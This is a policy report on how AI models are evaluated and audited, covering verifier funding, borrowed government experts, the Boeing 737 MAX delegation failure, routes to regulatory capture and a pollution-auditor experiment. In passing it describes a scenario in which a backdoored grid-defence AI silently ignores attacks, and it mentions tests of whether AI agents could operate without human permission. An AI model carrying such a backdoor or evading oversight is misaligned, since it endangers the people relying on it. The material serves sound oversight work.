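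Stating the level would prevent some misunderstandings. Without it, a company could truthfully say that it had passed an independent audit even if the auditor had seen only documents the company selected. Brundage and colleagues also propose that each conclusion lapse under stated conditions, such as the company giving the model new tools.

One proposal would create a nonprofit to supervise the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the auditors of American public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. A separate accreditation programme would award tiered certificates and specialist endorsements. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs in either direction.

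Kalkar and colleagues object to a system built around frontier companies and catastrophes. The organisations that use AI need evidence too, and many people will encounter AI through a benefits office, a school or an employer long before a model helps anyone make a weapon. Besides assurance that a model won't help with bioweapons, a hospital needs to know how often the model misreads its own patients' records and whether tired staff notice the mistakes.

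That kind of evaluation requires information from both the developer and the organisation using the system. Michigan's state auditor ran into this problem when the state's unemployment agency couldn't supply complete data about an algorithm it had bought from an outside company. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want the law to require developers to share information with verifiers who examine systems built by others. Customers would learn how the system performs in their own setting without seeing the developer's trade secrets.

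The two plans differ less on risks than the objection suggests, since Brundage and colleagues include everyday errors and social harms. They differ more on what to examine, because Brundage and colleagues start with the company while Kalkar and colleagues start with a particular use. A regulator could need both. But verifying every risky use of AI would take far more evaluators than now exist, so Kalkar and colleagues want lawmakers to reserve verification for uses where the harm could be severe and existing oversight is too weak. Both groups include people who work for evaluation organisations and might benefit from greater demand.

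Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their securities and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. AI companies can now choose evaluators in much the same way. Brundage and colleagues recognise the problem and call for urgent work on other ways to pay evaluators, while Kalkar and colleagues propose a specific one.

Under their plan, the law would make AI companies pay fees into a common fund, based on the size and complexity of the evaluations they need. A fund administrator would choose and pay the verifier for each evaluation, so a company could not pick a friendly verifier or dismiss a strict one. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeat evaluations and incident investigations, which neither the companies nor the original verifier could veto. Another part would support training and new verifiers. An experiment with pollution auditors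 in India gives some reason to think that changing who selects and pays auditors makes them report more honestly.

A fund would make a verifier less dependent on any one client, but it would not ease the shortage of verifiers. If only three organisations could test a model for biological risks, the administrator would keep choosing among those three, all of which might hope for other work from the company. Kalkar and colleagues would ban verifiers from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. The ban would remove an obvious temptation but might drive away firms that can't earn enough from verification alone.

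The fund also needs to be required by law. Kalkar and colleagues point to Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on the company's content decisions. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, and separate trustees protect its members from dismissal. But the board still relies on Meta to top up the trust. A voluntary fund for AI verification would have the same weakness, because companies could stop paying after a few unwelcome reports.

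## Borrowed staff and the work a regulator should keep

Besides using outside contractors and verifiers, a government can borrow experts to work inside a regulator for a year or two, with official duties and a manager there. The regulator then has someone on staff who can tell whether a test result makes sense. But a university or nonprofit often keeps paying that person's salary, and their next job may also come from outside the regulator.

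### Who pays and who directs the work

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, runs a fellowship for specialists in AI and biotechnology. It gives fellows about ten weeks of part-time training, helps them find a host in government or at a think tank, and pays them while they work there. The fellow and the host decide what the fellow works on. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates earned $70,000, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), an interview with Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot. He didn't want the pay to attract people who would later refuse a government salary. Horizon now has more than 100 fellows and alumni and was recruiting for 2027 in the summer of 2026, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

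The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 also lets federal agencies borrow staff temporarily from universities and nonprofits, but not from for-profit companies. The agency and the home employer negotiate who pays. When Benjamin Buchanan left Georgetown University to work on AI policy in the Biden White House, Georgetown kept paying him and the government reimbursed it every month, according to documents obtained for the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Members of Congress host fellows in their offices under House and Senate rules, not under this law, though press reports often say otherwise.

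European governments usually call a loan of staff a secondment. A national expert seconded to the European Commission normally stays on the payroll of a ministry or public agency at home, while the Commission pays an allowance and directs the work. The AI Office could borrow an engineer from a national cybersecurity agency this way without competing on salary, but few of those agencies have engineers to spare.

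A government could keep a reserve list of experts who have already passed security checks and call them up for a few days or weeks in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI has proposed such a list for the United States.

| Arrangement | Who pays the salary | Who directs the work | Main ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit fellowship | The nonprofit | The host office | Federal conflict-of-interest law in an agency; House or Senate rules in Congress |
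| US exchange assignment | The home employer, the agency or both | The agency | Federal conflict-of-interest law |
| Secondment to the Commission | The home employer, plus an allowance from the Commission | The Commission | Commission rules for seconded experts, who must serve only its interests |
| Emergency reserve (proposed) | The government, while the expert is on duty | The agency that calls the expert up | Lighter federal rules for people who work a limited number of days a year |

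American conflict-of-interest law bars officials from working on matters that would affect their own finances or those of an outside employer. For a borrowed official, that includes the home institution but not automatically its donors. A fellow whose nonprofit gets most of its money from an investor in an AI company could therefore help write rules for that company without breaking this law. Most of the controversy over borrowed AI staff has been about this gap.

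### The dispute over Horizon and RAND

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Washington. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, provide most of the foundation's money. The foundation is close to effective altruism, a movement in which many people fear that AI could cause a catastrophe. Open Philanthropy also committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017.

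Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, summarised the report. Each of the three senators working most closely with majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation had a fellow. Richard Blumenthal, who had recently unveiled plans for licensing AI, also had one, who had come straight from OpenAI. Other fellows worked in the departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security and for two congressional committees developing AI rules. Critics called this a conflict of interest and feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict companies sooner.

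Zwetsloot answered that Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy had incubated the fellowship and given it almost $3 million, but he described the relationship as "really hands-off". He also said that some people who have worked for AI companies are quite critical of them.

The reporting established who paid the fellows and where they worked, but didn't show a donor telling a fellow what to write. A later article, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, came closest to tracing an effect on policy. Two fellows' profiles on Horizon's website mentioned work on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign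 buyers of advanced chips. His office didn't answer the paper's question about whether the fellow had helped. Banks may well have wanted the bill anyway, since many national security conservatives favour tighter controls. Horizon had by then placed nine fellows with Republican members of Congress and six with Democrats, so a simple partisan explanation is unlikely.

RAND faced a different accusation, that its staff had drafted government policy while a foundation with strong views on the subject funded their work. President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, required companies developing the most powerful models to report their training and safety tests to the government. That December, Politico reported that RAND employees had given the White House "substantial" written drafts, especially for the section containing these requirements.

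Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, raised the matter in a letter to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz wrote that the order contained all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress that September, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on AI risks. According to Cruz, a RAND spokesperson had said that RAND only provided initial recommendations for some provisions.

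Matheny had told staff a few days before the signing that their analyses had informed a coming White House action, so RAND was clearly involved. It is less clear how much of the final text came from RAND. The match with the six recommendations is weaker evidence than Cruz suggests, since RAND may have recommended things that officials already planned to do. Cruz also described Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board, although he had left it in December 2023. Matheny belonged to the trust when RAND advised on the order, but its members have no financial stake in the company.

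In July 2024 Senator Cruz asked the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the departments of Commerce and Transportation how many AI staff they had borrowed, as Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries*, he noted that agencies had finished more than 100 tasks under the executive order after hiring only 150 people for AI work, and inferred that borrowed staff had done some of the tasks.

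Cruz's claim that "Big Tech" companies were paying officials was wrong as stated, because the law excludes companies. The funders he named were individuals who had made fortunes in technology. One was Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive and a heavy investor in AI. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022) reports that Schmidt's philanthropic initiative had indirectly paid some staff in the White House science office. Cruz had a better point about records, because agencies didn't have to report exchange assignments to the government's central personnel office, so the public couldn't count the borrowed staff or check who funded them.

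The senior Democrat on the House Science Committee joined its Republican chair in a letter asking NIST how its new AI institute would fund outside research. They complained of "self-referential findings" and a lack of rigorous critique in AI safety research, according to COSSA's *Congressional Leaders Seek Clarity and Commitment in NIST AI Safety Research Funding*.

The Buchanan documents, published in April 2026, added detail but didn't settle the argument. Buchanan's centre at Georgetown received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021, and Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in early 2021. In the White House, Buchanan helped design limits on chip exports to China, and Anthropic later urged the Trump administration to keep them. Buchanan said he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The Washington Examiner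 itself cautioned that his ties didn't mean donors had dictated his views.

President Trump revoked the AI order in January 2025. Later that year Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and Moskovitz transferred his Anthropic shares, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict. He can no longer profit personally from those shares, though the charity still can. The fellowships and exchange assignments have continued under both parties. Publishing each borrowed official's employer, duties and main funders would address much of the criticism and take very little effort.

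### Experts on call for an emergency

Fellows who take months to train and match arrive too late to help in a crisis that lasts a week. In November 2025 the Institute for Law & AI published a study of how the American government could bring in experts much faster. The institute's researchers interviewed current and former officials and consulted specialists from industry, universities and nonprofits.

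Interviewees said the hardest people to find were those who knew both AI and another field, such as biology or cybersecurity. One said cyber agencies lacked people who could manage projects involving both AI and cybersecurity. Another thought the national laboratories had more expertise than outsiders realised. The government had no complete list of AI security specialists with clearances, so an agency might not know that the person it needed already worked at another agency.

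The study sorts the expertise needed in a crisis into eight categories.

| Category | Example of emergency work |
|---|---|
| Foundational research and safety engineering | Work out why a model is misbehaving and how to control it |
| Model evaluation and red-teaming | Find out quickly what a model can do |
| Multi-agent safety | Stop several AI systems from colluding or amplifying each other's errors |
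| Engineering, hardware and monitoring | Track computing use, and roll back or shut down a system |
| Defence against attacks on models | Secure stolen or threatened weights and remove hidden backdoors |
| Application security and abuse prevention | Block prompts that get round a model's safeguards |
| Data integrity and forensics | Trace contaminated training data |
| Systems safety and risk governance | Check a model's security controls against standards |

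One of the study's scenarios shows why a single specialist would not be enough. Electricity grid operators use an AI system to detect cyberattacks, and it starts ignoring a type of attack it used to catch. The operators suspect a foreign government planted a backdoor. The system may be hiding an attack, but if they switch it off, they lose their shared monitoring during an international crisis. One team would have to search for the backdoor while others traced the model's origin, designed a way for people to override it and checked similar systems.

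The Institute for Law & AI makes six proposals. Agencies would list the AI security experts they already have. Congress or the executive branch would create a national reserve corps. Its members would train together and have pay and job protection similar to those of military reservists. Agencies would add emergency clauses to contracts so they could call on outside staff at short notice. The government would get a new power to hire AI security experts, speed up security clearances, and recruit more people who know how to hire specialists.

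The reserve corps is the most ambitious of these, and the institute thinks it is the only one that might meet the need on its own. But it would be vulnerable to conflicts of interest. If hackers stole a company's model, the government would need to know how dangerous the model was. The people who know it best work for that company, which would want to protect its reputation and need them for its own response. Reservists would serve under the lighter conflict rules for short-term government employees, so the agency would have to decide very quickly which reservists to keep off which tasks.

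As an alternative to the new hiring power, the institute suggests extending exchange assignments to private companies, with safeguards against undue influence. That would open up the largest pool of talent, but it would also let an AI company pay an official who works on AI policy, which Cruz wrongly thought was already allowed. The benefit could justify the risk for a week of technical work on a stolen model, but probably not for two years of writing rules.

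### What the FAA lost when it relied on Boeing

American aviation shows what can happen when a regulator delegates so much work that it no longer understands the product. The regulator delegated to employees of Boeing, a company it regulated, which was riskier than delegating to a nonprofit that doesn't sell aircraft.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. For decades it has let manufacturers' qualified employees check parts of a design on its behalf. It used to appoint these employees individually and deal with them directly. In 2009 it moved Boeing to a newer system, in which the company manages them through its own certification unit. The unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that oversaw it had about 45 employees.

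Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, and faulty readings set it off on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

In October 2019, a review panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The panel also found signs that Boeing had put undue pressure on members of the certification unit. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during flight testing, and the Transportation Department's inspector general later found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

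The House Transportation Committee's final report, in September 2020, said that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. According to the report, at least four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this and did not tell the agency.

Even if every delegate were honest, a regulator would still have to decide which parts of a product are new or dangerous enough to examine itself. The FAA let Boeing handle MCAS because the software seemed unremarkable, and it seemed unremarkable partly because the FAA knew so little about it. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it left a model's tests to contractors because the model looked like a small update. It needs in-house staff who can tell which changes are too important to delegate.

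Congress tightened the system in December 2020. The FAA now has to approve individual members of a manufacturer's unit, give them advisers inside the agency, and review the most critical design features and assumptions before it delegates work on them. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the law penalises supervisors who interfere with unit members' work for the FAA.

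Delegation continued because the FAA couldn't replace Boeing's engineers. An expert panel required by the new law reported in February 2024 that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had reduced but not eliminated opportunities for retaliation, partly because the company could still influence members' pay. In 2019, the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the safety certificate for each new 737 MAX. It began returning part of that job in September 2025.

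### Which tests a public body should run itself

A regulator can't do everything itself, so it needs a way to choose which work to keep. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compared nine systems for auditing risky products and companies, including aircraft, medical software, nuclear cybersecurity and company accounts. Public bodies did more of the auditing when an industry's failures could badly hurt outsiders, when the risks were poorly understood, when auditors had to see sensitive information, and when checking a company's claims was expensive. Private auditors did more when there were many audits to do and the methods were standard.

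Stein and colleagues divide an audit into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Companies and outside researchers can help develop almost any test. For the most critical tests, they want public bodies, or auditors those bodies appoint, to collect and judge the evidence.

Applied to biological weapons, the criteria give different answers for different kinds of test.

| Criterion | Multiple-choice questions about viruses | Red-teaming a model without its safeguards |
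|---|---|---|
| Possible harm to others | High | High |
| Uncertainty about the risk | High | High |
| Secrecy needed | Moderate; leaked questions could end up in training data | High; successful prompts could guide an attacker |
| Cost of checking the result | Low; someone else can run the questions again | High; the result depends on the testers' skill and time |
| Suitable tester | A private evaluator under public oversight | The public body or testers it appoints |

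For red-teaming, all four criteria favour public control, and because only a few companies build the most capable models, the number of tests may be manageable. The regulator doesn't have to employ every virologist itself. The AI Office's contractors would count as publicly appointed testers, since the Office chooses and pays them. A borrowed fellow could also do much of the work, but fellows leave after a year or two, so at least one permanent official needs to know each important test well. Officials should also keep the choice of what to delegate, which the FAA failed to do.

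Stein and colleagues suggest that a team testing a critical model could include senior people from the AI company, along with officials and outside experts. Given what happened with the 737 MAX, a regulator would be wise to let the company's people explain the system but not help judge it.

The study describes who audits each industry but doesn't measure how well they do it. This limitation matters most for aviation, which the study ranks among the industries with the most public involvement. That is legally correct, but Boeing's employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX.

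Stein and colleagues estimate that a public body in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU could need hundreds of employees for AI audits, with up to a dozen gathering evidence on a single threat. At a dozen per threat, the 36 people who evaluated models for the AI Office when enforcement began could have handled three threats at a time if they had done nothing else.

They reached the estimate by scaling the number of auditing staff at regulators in other industries to an AI industry with yearly revenue of $25 billion, the American figure they used for 2024. Aviation's 1,800 staff became 600 to 900, and the 1,200 for medical devices became 100 to 200. The 40 people who audit cybersecurity at nuclear plants became 1,250 to 2,000, an increase that reflects the method more than AI's need for auditors. They call their figures rough and acknowledge that revenue may not track the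 demand for audits. For example, a company could double its sales without releasing another model.

"Hundreds" is still plausible, because a single serious test can occupy many people. But a large total doesn't guarantee close oversight. By the same count, American aviation regulators had about 1,800 people for this kind of work, but only about 45 worked in the office that oversaw Boeing's certification unit.

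## Money, access and careers as routes to capture

Boeing could influence the pay of the employees who checked its aircraft for the FAA. Outside AI evaluators don't work for the companies they test, but those companies may pay their fees, control what they can see and offer them jobs later. Donors may influence what an evaluator studies. People who share a view of AI may also make the same judgements, even without any payment between them.

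In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues count a case as regulatory capture only if industry influence produced a policy outcome against the public interest. Biased advice alone therefore doesn't qualify, nor does a good rule that a company persuaded officials to adopt or a bad rule that officials thought up themselves. The definition leaves out donors, though regulation can also serve a donor's cause at the public's expense.

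### Payment by the tested company

A company that pays its evaluator can take its next model to a different evaluator if it dislikes the report. To keep the work, the evaluator may stop looking for dangerous behaviour a few days early or describe its findings in milder words, even if the company never asks it to.

Credit ratings offer some evidence that this happens. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

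Apollo Research, which is examining OpenAI's safety claims from inside the company, generally charges the organisations it works for the market price. According to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the result, takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and excludes staff from evaluating organisations in which they have a financial interest. These rules prevent a company from paying for a particular result, but it can still choose not to hire Apollo again.

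Barnes, who leads METR, wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that the organization had not accepted payment from leading AI companies for running evaluations.

If fees influence evaluators' findings, evaluators who charge should report fewer problems than those who don't, given the same model and the same access. No one seems to have made this comparison for AI, and METR and Apollo are working on different questions at OpenAI. The case against company-paid AI evaluation therefore rests mostly on evidence from other industries. It would look weaker if evaluators regularly published damaging reports and the same companies kept hiring them.

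### Access and free computing

An evaluator that takes no money from a company may still need its permission to do the work. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) gives an unusually frank account of how this can affect a report. METR investigated whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start operating without human knowledge or permission. All four companies let it test their most capable internal models and gave it confidential information.

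The companies couldn't veto the public report, but any of them could have left the project silently before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. In a footnote, METR explains that its work depends on strong relationships with companies and that this affected the project's design and smaller decisions. It contested redactions only when it had fairly strong reasons and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

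METR stands by its conclusions, and most of these choices are easy to defend individually. Any careful researcher drops a claim the evidence doesn't support. But a regulator with a few dozen evaluators might badly want a comparison between companies, because it has to decide which to inspect first.

Free computing creates a similar dependence. METR uses "significant free tokens", meaning free use of companies' models, for its evaluations, research and engineering. It doesn't publish what the tokens would have cost, so outsiders can't judge how much its work would suffer if a company withdrew them.

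There is also evidence against this worry. METR's terms have become much better since its early work on GPT-4 and Claude, which it did under non-disclosure agreements. According to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR had no right at that time to tell anyone outside the companies what it found, and too little access for a proper evaluation. Anthropic also gave METR deeper access after METR had criticised one of its risk reports, though that is only one company's response.

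### The next job

Most people who can test a frontier model could also work for a company that builds one. Someone who hopes to be hired by such a company may avoid annoying it, even without a job offer.

Evidence from older industries is mixed. *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel's policy brief for the AI institute Mila, cites evidence that commissioners who later took industry jobs became more supportive of industry in their last year in office. But some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average. Both could be true, since a reputation for toughness can show competence, while a favour in the final months carries little risk. An AI company hiring for its safety team presumably wants people who are good at finding flaws, which gives ambitious evaluators a reason to find them.

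People can move quickly from writing rules to working for a company. Nitarshan Rajkumar was one of the EU code's vice-chairs. GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists him as working on international policy at Anthropic when he spoke at a GovAI event in November 2025, four months after the final code came out. Nothing in the public record suggests that the prospect of this job affected his drafting, but the public had no way to know whether any of the drafters were already talking to companies about jobs.

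Younger researchers face the same choice of employers. GovAI hosted 81 people on three-month fellowships in 2025. Some went on to the UK institute or to think tanks, and others to Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Researchers could test whether hoping for a company job softens criticism by comparing what future company employees wrote in their last year outside industry with what their colleagues wrote. If the two groups were equally critical, there would be much less reason to worry.

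### Who funds the evaluators

Donations let METR refuse companies' money, but they raise questions about the donors. Some research groups, such as Epoch AI, also have other income. Epoch does paid work for industry and charges at least as much as consultants do, so that it doesn't subsidise its partners. It discloses research sponsorship and invests part of its funds in AI and chip companies, according to Epoch AI's *Support us*. The shares are part of a diversified portfolio, but Epoch would still lose money if bad news about AI lowered their price.

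| Organisation | Date of disclosure | Sources of money | Ties to AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Undated | The Audacious Project, Pew, Packard, Schmidt Sciences, Longview's pooled funds, recommendations by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the UK institute and others; a contract with the AI Office | No company money and no donations from employees of frontier companies; free use of models |
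| Apollo Research | November 2025 | Fees from the organisations it works for | May charge the companies it evaluates |
| GovAI | 2025 | Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and smaller donors | Advises companies on their safety policies |
| Epoch AI | Undated | Includes paid partnerships and investments | Some industry clients; owns AI and chip shares |

METR, Apollo and GovAI don't say what share of their income each source provides. METR says only that its AI Office contract is a small part. This contract covers loss-of-control risks, so it may belong to the part of the EU tender whose winner isn't publicly known. GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, nearly twice as much as the year before, and about 60% of it went on staff. If Coefficient Giving paid for most of that, many people would lose their jobs if it stopped, whereas GovAI could probably manage if it had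 paid for only a fifth. GovAI's list of funders doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support both METR and GovAI. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, paid for much of the work in the Horizon and RAND dispute. METR doesn't name it as a donor, but METR's list is incomplete.

Critics in that dispute said a few rich donors who fear an AI catastrophe were steering policy towards their own concern. That could be true even if no donor dictated anybody's conclusions. A foundation that worries about engineered pandemics will fund people who study them, some of those people will become the leading experts, and a regulator that wants advice will call them. Researchers with other interests may be equally good but have no institute, fellowship or time to answer the regulator's questions.

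Horizon's director replied that its main funder stays out of its work. METR argues that independent funding has been crucial to choosing the most promising research and helps keep its results accurate. The groups can also point out that someone has to fund their work, and that a donor with no model to sell has less reason than an AI company to want a reassuring result.

GovAI's research partly supports the groups' side. Of the five studies from 2025 that GovAI highlights, four cover infrastructure for AI agents, public opinion, firms' exposure to language models, and the cost of building data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Only the fifth is about a catastrophe. It estimates how much AI could raise the danger of bioterrorism. In one scenario, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to 1%. GovAI had six subject experts and five experienced forecasters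 review the estimate, and they arrived at similar, very uncertain figures.

This shows that GovAI works on much more than its donors' best-known fear, but GovAI chose the highlights, and they don't show which proposals never got funding. The defence would be stronger with an example of a group that published something its main donor disliked and kept its grant. Critics would have a stronger case if groups with different funders reached predictably different conclusions from the same data.

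### A shared outlook

Companies and donors can gain influence by supporting people who already agree with them, without changing anyone's mind. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that industry supports people "who genuinely have ideological commitments that happen to line up with theirs". A company can give such a researcher a professorship or a seat on an advisory board, so more people hear the researcher's view even though the researcher stays honest.

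Overlapping roles can spread one outlook through a system. GovAI advises AI companies on their safety policies and helps officials understand those policies. One of its directors was a vice-chair for the EU code, and GovAI is a subcontractor on the EU's tests for biological and chemical risks. Its annual report also lists Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who now chairs the EU's scientific panel, as a board member. If he is still on the board, he has an obvious reason to stay out of discussions of GovAI's work.

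GovAI holds these roles because few organisations know the subject as well. Experts who know each other do disagree in public, for example about whether OpenAI's terms for outside evaluators are good enough, and this counts against the idea that they think alike. A regulator could learn more by showing the same evidence to competent people from another field, such as nuclear safety, and seeing whether they reach the same conclusion.

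### What policy experts have seen

Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. Most were with Americans from government, universities and civil society. Nobody they contacted worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most at the time.

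| Type of influence | Interviews (out of 17) |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Direct advocacy, such as meetings and dinners | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling information | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy, though many worried about how much influence the companies had. The majority feared weak rules or none at all. Only three discussed the older theory that big companies use strict rules to keep out competitors.

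The table counts interviews, so it can't show how strongly any of these methods affects policy. Showing people a list also makes them more likely to mention what is on it. The questions were about industry, so the study couldn't reveal much about philanthropic donors. Its first author was a fellow at RAND, which had received millions from Open Philanthropy for AI work. That doesn't make the findings wrong, but a study of donors' influence would need researchers with other funding.

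The ten interviews about academics matter most for regulators that rely on universities. Companies fund laboratories, and researchers who study large models often need a company's computers. Wei and colleagues cite several earlier studies on this, including a 2021 paper by Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla that compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Widespread funding gives companies an opportunity to influence research, but showing that they use it would require comparing funded and unfunded researchers who study the same question.

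Studies based on news reports have a similar limit, because the reports can show what companies tried but seldom whether a rule would otherwise have been different. One such study, by researchers from four universities, found 27 established patterns of corporate capture in articles about large AI events, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*.

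### Who brings evidence to American regulators

When an American agency proposes a rule, it normally has to invite and consider written comments from the public. Many fear that companies use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can interpret. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in AI policy.

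The researchers collected 13,698 comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information from ten federal agencies. They removed short submissions, mass campaigns and unreadable files, which left 2,664 comments. AI models then extracted the sources each comment cited, and the researchers checked samples by hand.

Businesses cited fewer sources than most other organisations, and only individuals cited fewer. In comments of equal length, universities cited 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, civil society groups 2.3 times as many and trade associations 1.7 times as many. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses.

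These results make it hard to argue that companies overwhelm regulators with evidence through public comments. They also fit the interviews, in which one expert mentioned information overload and nine mentioned companies controlling information, often by withholding it. A company can gain more by leaving details of how it trained its model out of a comment than by adding 50 footnotes.

Industry's share of the evidence is somewhat larger than the figures for businesses alone, because trade associations often speak for companies. Trade associations cited laws and court cases at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. The study classified sources by who submitted them and didn't examine who paid for the research, so a professor's comment counts as a university comment even if an AI company funded the professor's laboratory.

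Outside experts can narrow what a regulator reads by citing their own work. Slightly more than half of the 779 commenters in this part of the study cited their own organisation's work at least once, and 38 of them made 55% of all such citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Citing your own work is often reasonable, since an evaluator that has run the only test of a particular ability has no other test to cite. But an official who reads five submissions from the same small circle may mistake one group's research for a consensus.

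Tran and colleagues couldn't measure whether any of this changed a rule, partly because many of the requests haven't led to one. Peru's communications and energy regulators make this easier to study. They publish a table of the comments they received and explain why they accepted or rejected them, as von Knebel describes.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on company-paid inspection comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, certain polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator.

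Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, and everyone involved agreed that the reports were unreliable, even though the rules included good safeguards. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could work for the same plant for no more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off an auditor who filed false reports. An audit cost around 24,000 rupees (roughly $500), less than the normal cost of taking the required samples, and some auditors had evidently not taken them.

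Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. They chose these plants at random and made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and leave a modest profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit.
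- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of readings falsely showed a plant meeting the pollution standard. Many of the invented figures were just below the limit, where they looked plausible and drew little attention. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to falsely report compliance, which cut the rate by 23 percentage points to about 6%.

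Some firms audited plants under both systems in the same year, nine in the first year and 15 in the second, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. The improvement remained in this comparison, with the same firms reporting more honestly when an honest report would no longer lose them a client.

The reformed plants also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other plants', a modest reduction compared with the differences between plants. The dirtiest plants cut their pollution the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations.

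The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody repeats the readings, a plant can bribe its assigned auditor. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings in business even with some checking. If the fee is too low, an auditor loses money by doing the job properly.

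3ie (2019), which helped fund the study, reports that Gujarat's regulator approved a permanent version in 2012 and put it into effect in January 2015, with random assignment, a predetermined fee and rechecks by academic auditors. It is unclear whether this version kept the bonus for accuracy. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* describes the new rules only as part of what the experiment tested.

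### What carries over to AI

The comparison of firms with themselves is the most useful result for AI because it suggests that an evaluator's good character and written principles may not be enough when clients can punish honesty. Nearly three in ten readings in Gujarat were false despite the old safeguards of certificates, rotation and the threat of expulsion, which is also a warning for the American states that plan to license or register AI verifiers.

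Repeating the work would be harder. Two teams can measure the smoke from the same chimney and expect similar numbers. A regulator could check an automated AI test the same way by rerunning a random fifth of the questions on the same version of the model. But if a second red team finds a new way past the safeguards, that doesn't show that the first team lied. The regulator would have to compare how hard each team tried, using full records of their attempts.

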